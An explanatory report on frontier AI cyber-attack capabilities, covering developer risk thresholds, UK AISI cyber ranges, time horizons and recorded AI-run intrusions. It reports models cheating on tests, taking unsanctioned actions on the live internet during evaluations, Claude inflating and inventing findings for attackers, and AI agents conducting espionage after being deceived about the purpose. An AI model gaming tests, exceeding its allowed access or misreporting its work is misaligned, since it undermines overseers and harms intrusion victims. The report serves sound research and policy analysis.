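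Dangerous capabilities are easier to confirm for cyber attacks, so the period of doubt can be short. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra under a precautionary rule because it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It confirmed them on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Whether a model has crossed a biological threshold may never be settled as clearly, because nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment.

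The precautionary rule can trigger protections that block legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes stop defensive security tasks. The rule also makes the labels less informative, since "High" may mean that a model is dangerous or only that the tests have become too easy. Someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to apply the rule. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. The same difficulty arises whenever a model passes the available tests.

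A model can cross a capability threshold and still get a low risk rating, because risk also depends on safeguards and on how much damage an attack could do. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", although Claude Opus 4.6 had strong knowledge of both fields. It gave novel weapons a higher risk rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", even though it judged that the model could not yet help much with them. Anthropic already had its strongest protections in place against help with known weapons, and it believed that a novel weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19.

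### Developers as their own judges

One criticism is that the companies write these rules, test their own models and decide whether the models have passed. The Dukakis Institute, an advocacy group, describes Critical as "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". It credits the company with being unusually open about Astra, including about facts against its own interest, but objects that outsiders have no common scale on which to place the result.

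At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. An outside party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

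Companies also interpret their own rules. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused only part of the training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It then judged the new safeguards sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September. This may have been sensible, but outsiders had little to check the decision against because, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted, the framework gave no details of the tests.

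METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the part of Anthropic's February report that covers automated research. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding that the risk was very low. The review shows that a developer's confident rating can rest on an argument that informed reviewers find weak, though it does not show that the chemical and biological ratings were wrong.

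In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of the protections behind its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons had not been running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. According to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then raised the rating, though to no higher than "low". The February rating had therefore relied on a safeguard with a gap that Anthropic had missed and that only Anthropic was in a position to find.

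In the developers' defence, they know their models better than anyone, and both companies added costly protections in 2025 although the evidence did not show that their models had reached the companies' own thresholds. They probably would not have done that if they had set the thresholds purely for their own convenience. Yet Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It also says that no well-established organisations or procedures yet exist for the kind of public outside review it wants for its risk reports.

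## Measuring what AI can do in cyber attacks

Most of the public evidence about AI and hacking comes from security puzzles, which test one skill at a time, and cyber ranges, which test whether a model can carry an attack through a whole simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023 and has repeatedly had to make its tests harder as the models improved.

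### Security puzzles

The usual puzzle is a capture-the-flag challenge, like those in RAND's trial. The solver passes by retrieving a hidden string of text, so marking is simple. The institute has 96 such narrow tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, based on the experience a person would typically need. The easiest level suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The next two levels require roughly one to three years and three to ten years of security experience, and "expert" tasks require more than ten.

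No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That figure is an average over five attempts at each task. It could come from a model that always solves about three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, or from one that can solve them all but often fails. The second model would be more dangerous, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently had a 73 per cent chance of success, the second model would fail all five attempts on only about one task in 700.

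Small differences between scores mean little. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on the institute's expert tasks and 99 per cent on tasks one level below. The technology news site The Decoder ranked GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, although the institute's April figure for Mythos Preview was higher.

A puzzle score describes a model working alone, so it is at best an indirect guide to uplift, the help that AI gives a human attacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, nonetheless uses puzzles to measure uplift, and multi-step tests to measure what AI can do by itself. The first use seems doubtful after RAND's trial, in which chatbot advice brought no significant gain, because a model can be good at puzzles and still be little help to someone who has to carry out its advice.

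Puzzles also leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. The institute began building its own ranges for these reasons.

The best models now solve nearly every puzzle in many test sets. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's average success rate was 100 per cent on two of the company's groups of single-skill challenges, up from 94 and 85 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score means the test is too easy to show how much more the model can do. To get a better idea of the model's limit, OpenAI rebuilt one test, ExploitBench, with software flaws from the previous three months. The model scored 100 per cent on the original and 39 per cent on the new version,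 according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. The recent flaws may have been harder, or the model may have seen some of the older ones in training. Cheating can also make scores misleading, and The Decoder reported that every model in one round of the institute's tests tried to cheat.

### Cyber ranges

A range requires many of these skills in sequence. The institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model's score is the number of steps it completes using at most 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

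In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The advance came mainly from the three complete runs, since the other seven averaged only about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing all 32. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96 per cent chance of success at each one to finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and a little over 98 per cent to finish 60 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones. It is not clear from a stall alone why the model got stuck. AISI points out that it may lack the security skill for that step or may be unable to keep a long plan going.

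AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around the computers that control industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The original version had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

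Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions had been equally good at The Last Ones, the later one would still have led by at least this much by chance nearly one time in five. The later version's completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement. The institute concluded that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

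| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

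The first two ranges simulate weakly defended networks, with flaws planted to leave a route through. Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security and no planted route. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model's goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did.

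The institute published these results, from tests of OpenAI's models, on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to succeed, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove perfect reliability, but a model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would have only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding every time.

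Zero Energy is better evidence of independent skill than the earlier ranges, because the models had to find weaknesses the designers had not intended. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its other ranges. The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level for cyber.

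*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's many caveats. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do. It also had to turn off some of the network's protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. The network was small and had no real users, none of the outside cloud services that most organisations now use, and none of the old, forgotten systems that companies accumulate. Some of these differences may have made the task easier than a real attack, but a real network with many neglected machines could be easier still to attack.

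Other results suggest that strong defences still stop some capable models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in various targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This is hard to reconcile with Zero Energy unless the two organisations define "hardened" differently, as the term has no agreed definition. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, did not complete the institute's hardest cyber range.

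### Time horizons

A time horizon summarises many task results in one number that researchers can track over the years. The institute mostly reports an 80 per cent horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which it estimates a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

To calculate a model's 80 per cent horizon, the institute first gives each of its narrow cyber tasks a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks and estimates how its success rate changes with task length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds on 85 per cent of tasks that take an expert 30 minutes and 75 per cent of those that take an hour. If each doubling in length lowers the success rate by the same amount, the model's 80 per cent horizon is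 about 42 minutes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. The 16 minutes is how long the tasks take a human, and the model may take more or less time. Some tasks that are quick for humans are hard for models, and some slow ones are easy, so the horizon is only a rough guide to whether a model will succeed at a particular task. The 80 per cent threshold measures fairly dependable performance, so an attacker who can tolerate several failures could use the same model on longer tasks.

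In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The difference is larger than it sounds because the growth compounds:

growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

If the horizon doubles every eight months, it becomes about 2.8 times as long in one year and 8 times as long in two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it becomes about 5.9 times as long in one year and about 34 times as long in two. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. There is no reason to expect harm to grow at the same rate as task length.

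Each estimate rests on only a few models. Leaving out any one of them would put the February doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold a year. AISI calculated that METR's separate results on software tasks implied a doubling time of about 4.2 months over the same period. Two organisations with different tasks found a similar pace, which makes it less likely that the trend comes from a quirk of the cyber puzzles.

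Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both cyber trends. The institute could not tell whether progress had sped up for good or jumped once, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed a limit on tokens. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its success rate does not drop to 80 per cent at any task length tested. Its horizon must then be longer than the longest tasks, but the data cannot show by how much.

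The institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. This keeps scores comparable, because newer models benefit more from large token budgets. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. But the limit makes models look weaker than they are. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the limit, though a whole range needs more tokens than a single puzzle. The institute also gave the models only simple supporting software. An attacker willing to pay for more computing and better tools could expect better results.

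The human times are uncertain too, especially for the longest tasks, where the institute timed only a few people. If those experts were unusually slow, the estimated time horizons of the newest models are too long. Adding more long tasks would make the estimates more reliable, but such tasks are expensive to build and to time, and if models keep improving at the recent pace, they may soon be able to complete those as well.

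### An open range

The institute has not released The Last Ones as an open test, so other researchers cannot check a result by running it themselves. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, provides a set of ranges that anyone can use, along with software for running models on them and checking the results.

The Fudan design tests getting into a network separately from spreading through it. To test getting in, the team used 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws. Eighteen of the flaws had not been publicly disclosed, 56 were already public, and the team planted the other 36. To test spreading, the team built eight company-like networks with 156 computers in total. Of these, 43 lie on a route to the goal and 113 are decoys, which make the networks more realistic because most machines in a real network are of no immediate use to an attacker.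 Some of the networks also have antivirus software, traps that attract intruders, or an AI agent that defends the network by reacting to suspicious activity.

The team tested six AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found and exploited an average of 16.1 per cent of the web flaws and completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the networks. More specific hints raised these figures to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind on the web flaws, with 14.6 per cent, but completed 15.0 per cent of the tasks inside the networks. The team excluded 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons.

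The web score probably understates the danger because it measures the share of all known flaws that a system found, while an intruder may need only one. A system that misses most flaws can still find at least one in most applications. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws across 12 of the 15 applications, though not every flaw would give an attacker control of a machine.

Results also varied considerably between attempts at the same task. GPT-5.5's score inside the networks rose from 31.7 to 43.9 per cent when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Within the web applications, its success rate fell from 35 per cent for flaws two interactions away from the starting page to 11 per cent for those six away. Inside the networks, the systems wasted effort on computers with nothing to exploit and often failed to use information from computers they had taken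 over.

These scores are much lower than the Astra models' perfect record on Zero Energy, partly because the Astra models are newer and partly because Liu, Dai and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours. Under that rule, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed Zero Energy every time, since even its fastest run took more than five hours. The time limit makes the tests cheaper to run but excludes the slow, persistent work that newer models are good at.

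### What the tests leave out

The biggest gap in these tests is the lack of active defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have none, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its computers, but nobody, human or AI, investigates alerts or cuts off an intruder. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasts long enough for a competent security team to notice and respond, but the tests cannot show how often one would.

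The limited evidence suggests that AI systems have improved less at stealth than at other skills. The systems in the Fudan ranges repeatedly triggered traps and left warning signs, although some recovered after antivirus software blocked them. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its other scores rose. An attacker that is easily detected might do badly against a well-staffed bank but could still succeed against a small business where nobody is watching the alarms. AISI's claim for Mythos Preview was limited to small, weakly defended networks of that kind.

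The UK ranges also leave out much of the work of breaking into a network. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin after the attacker has gained access. In Zero Energy, the models started without a user account and should first have had to get past the outward-facing machines, but the configuration mistake let them skip that stage. A success rate from a range that begins inside the network therefore does not count attacks that would have failed at entry. The Fudan tests cover entry through websites but score it separately. Real intruders can also get in by deceiving staff, which a range without real users cannot test.

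Zorz also notes that the institute did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, and that a person steering them might improve their results. Taking over a simulated network does not include choosing a worthwhile victim, making money from the intrusion or escaping arrest. A range result is therefore good evidence about one part of an attack, but weak evidence about how many attacks will follow.

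More realistic tests can be more dangerous to run. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own evaluations.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after that incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. The institute had originally allowed internet access because human attackers have it, so the new controls may make some tests less realistic. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since the people and organisations affected had never agreed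 to take part.

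## Recorded use of AI in real cyber attacks

OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse of its models in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, with activities that included hacking, scams, covert propaganda and political repression. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. A month later, Anthropic disclosed an operation in which AI had done most of the hacking. Both accounts can be true, because an AI agent can carry out a familiar kind of attack.

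Attackers' use of AI changed quickly during 2025. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, on what the company saw. In March, attackers were copying text from a chatbot to build malicious software and fake emails. After Anthropic released Claude Code, attackers used it to write their programs faster. By June, the company had found a case in which AI took part in the break-ins themselves, though people still directed it throughout.

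### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

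People chose the targets and built software that divided each attack among several copies of Claude Code. The AI then explored the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that each attack needed a human decision at perhaps four to six points. A person had to approve the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The attackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity only after it had gone on for some time.

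The report's best-known figure is Anthropic's estimate, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. An operator can run five attacks with the effort that one used to take if AI does 80 per cent of the work, and ten if it does 90 per cent. Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, which fits the top of the range. However, the percentage appears to leave out the preparation. People built the software, and Klein called that the hardest part of the whole system.

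Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which reduced the time AI saved them. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the disclosure

Critics objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let one victim recognise an intruder that has attacked another. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, defenders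 could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. The US government's cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese state espionage.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had actually sped up compared with ordinary hacking tools, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the AI's output was. An error in Anthropic's announcement also weakened its case. The announcement first put the peak at thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is much lower, but still too fast for a person to have typed each request.

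Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with the company. He accepted that people had mattered, and told CyberScoop that this was why Anthropic had called the operation "not fully automatic". His reply only partly answers Beaumont. Some defenders could look for the same intruder, but the public still has to take Anthropic's word for most of the account.

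The attribution to China also drew questions. In support of it, Klein pointed to overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and to targets that China's state security ministry would want. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use an American model, whose developer was likely to notice the activity, when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity. A simpler explanation is that they wanted a good tool and accepted the risk of losing access to it.

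These doubts weaken the figure of 80 to 90 per cent more than the claim that AI was operating the attack. The report itself says that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, which was Beaumont's complaint. The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools and put its own effort into connecting them to the AI. The attack was new in that AI operated it, and later reports have made this claim easier to believe.

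### State, criminal and individual users

In September 2026, Anthropic published cases of seven kinds of misuse, including biological misuse, that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the cyber cases, the method it had described in November 2025 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Part of the reason is that anyone can now download software that does much of what the Chinese group had to build for itself, so the step Klein had called the hardest is no longer much of a barrier.

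In one case, a Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with government, defence and diplomacy in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator's targets and methods were consistent with state espionage. AI automated much of the operation, from preparation to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, but a person chose each target and adjusted the automated processes when needed. The stolen data included email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

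In another case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. AI agents explored the targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings, with little supervision for hours or days at a time. The activist broke into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list, then combined the stolen data with older leaks in a service that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement. This success rate of about one in three is higher than the Chinese group's, but small political organisations are probably much easier to break into than large technology companies.

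Criminals gained mostly speed and volume. Some breaches took two or three hours, and individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel. None of the cyber operations in the report depended on an entirely new kind of technique, but AI cut the labour that each attack required while leaving the potential payoff much the same. In an invented example, an attack on a small business brings in $2,000 on average. If the skilled labour costs $5,000, the attack loses money, but if AI cuts that cost to $200, attacking such businesses becomes profitable. Cheaper attacks can therefore increase the number of attempts even if each one is no more likely to succeed.

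People chose the targets, reviewed the results and usually also turned the stolen data into money. More AI autonomy did not always mean more harm, as a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable families, and points to the strong safeguards on Mythos. All its cases involved weaker models. Recorded attacks therefore lag behind the test results and do not show the limits of what current AI can do.

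### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a broader sample of misuse than the headline cases. It includes only accounts with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

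The score adds these parts, whereas estimates of expected harm multiply their factors. With multiplication, a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Addition keeps that user visible to investigators, but it also means the score cannot be used to forecast whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The share also depends on their cut-off for medium risk, because many accounts scored just below it. They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which may well be right, but a hand-picked set of banned accounts cannot establish it.

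Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Sixty-nine per cent used AI to develop malicious software or other capabilities, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. In most of Anthropic's September cases, by contrast, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. The two periods overlap by about four months, so timing is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were unusual.

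Neither a user's technical skill nor the number of methods they tried predicted the rest of the risk score well. The Chinese espionage group scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 methods catalogued in ATT&CK, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because its AI linked the steps together and decided what to do next, which ATT&CK does not cover. Using an agent was no longer distinctive, as 80 per cent of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

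### Evidence from Google

Google develops the Gemini models and also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims, so it comes across attacks that used other companies' models. Its quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers had become more productive at research, deception and writing malware in the last months of 2025.

In May, Google described an attack program for a previously unknown flaw, the first such program that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have found it in time to stop them. Google did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. Its evidence for AI use was the style of the code, which had textbook-like explanations and an invented severity rating. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and attackers could learn to remove such signs from their code.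 Google also found that attackers most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

By September, criminals were using AI agents for whole projects. One group of agents helped a criminal build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider.

In November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of several agents that found flaws, wrote attacks and carried them out without human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state, but its analysts inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian.

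Earlier in the year, CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational" and argued that AI was mainly making existing methods faster and cheaper. As a more representative case, it cited a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT but directed every stage. Google's case shows that fully automated attacks now happen, but not that they are typical, so CSIS may still be right about most attacks.

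Whether it counts as a first depends on how small the human role has to be. Someone still built the system, and its settings file included instructions on where the user should enter the keys for AI services. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, though people usually still chose the targets.

The automated tools also sacrificed stealth for speed, leaving many traces. This fits the weak results for stealth in simulated attacks. Much AI-written attack code fails. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two serious flaws. Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Google judged that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

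Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. A doubling is probably too large to be chance. But the count covers attackers whether or not they used AI, and it depends on how many attacks defenders find.

### Why incidents are hard to count

Developers see only their own services, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. One Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. The system that Google found in November ran partly on locally hosted models, where no developer could monitor the requests. Attackers also steal customers' access to AI, so that their requests seem to come from a legitimate business. The French-speaking activist used stolen access for a month. Investigators such as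 Mandiant can see the damage whichever model an attacker used, but they may have to guess what part AI played.

Developers also catch careless and noisy attackers more easily, and a state that wants secrecy can use a private model, as Saade pointed out. The most capable attackers may therefore be missing from the record.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* points out that disclosing bad news can make a company look transparent, although vague disclosures can provoke a backlash. Because of this incentive, the published cases may not be representative of actual attacks, though that is no reason to think they are false.

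The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without AI. CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike, which recorded 89 per cent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. This figure may reflect how fast criminals are adopting AI, but it cannot measure how much AI has added to crime. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 attacks every year, if the share by groups using AI rose from 10 to 19 per cent, attacks by AI users would rise by 90 per cent while the total stayed the same.

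That problem gets worse as AI spreads. In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, there are no attackers without AI left to use as a comparison. Klein's estimate that the Chinese campaign would have needed ten people without AI is informed but hypothetical.

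Analysts can sometimes compare a single step of an attack with and without AI. CSIS reports two such results. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written fake emails as on traditional ones. CrowdStrike examined malware from a Russian state group that had built AI into its information-gathering, and found no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication. These results suggest that AI's usefulness can vary widely between stages of an attack, which is hard to see when an incident report gives only the outcome of the whole operation.

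## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Incident reports leave out attacks that never happened because somebody used AI to find and fix a flaw first. A developer who finds a software flaw can write a repair, called a patch, while an attacker who finds it can use it to break in. AI that speeds up the search helps both, so the outcome depends on how long it takes, once a flaw is found, to write the patch and install it on the machines at risk.

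Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the new version of the software with the old one. In an invented example, attackers need 40 days to build a working attack this way, so a company that takes 30 days to install the patch is protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the same company is exposed for 25 days. An AI that writes patches faster would not shorten that gap, because the company spends the 30 days testing and installing the patch.

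### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected technology and security firms. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI attacks more likely that year. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic planned to let the people who maintain important software find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* adds Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

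Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to Particle News, they included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Human reviewers had missed both. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs the software and they install the repair.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because few had access to the model and security researchers normally keep a flaw's details secret until a patch is ready. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the launch to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and noted that the world later adjusted to much stronger models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suspect that AI companies warn about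 their own models partly to attract investment.

AISI's tests independently checked the model's ability, but not the number or severity of the flaws. Australia's cyber security agency, the ASD, pointed out that researchers had reproduced many of the discoveries with cheap open-weight models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. This makes the flaws more credible but the restriction less useful. However, a flaw is much easier to find when a researcher already knows where it is, so reproducing a discovery does not show that the cheaper model would have made it.

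The ASD also warned that defenders could no longer assume attackers would be many months behind. Evidence from July 2026 partly supports this. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's 32-step range about three months earlier. In a harder test, models had to turn 41 recent flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, while the best closed models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. Defenders therefore had a short head start on attacks against weak networks and a longer one on attacks against well-defended software.

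### The PHP emergency

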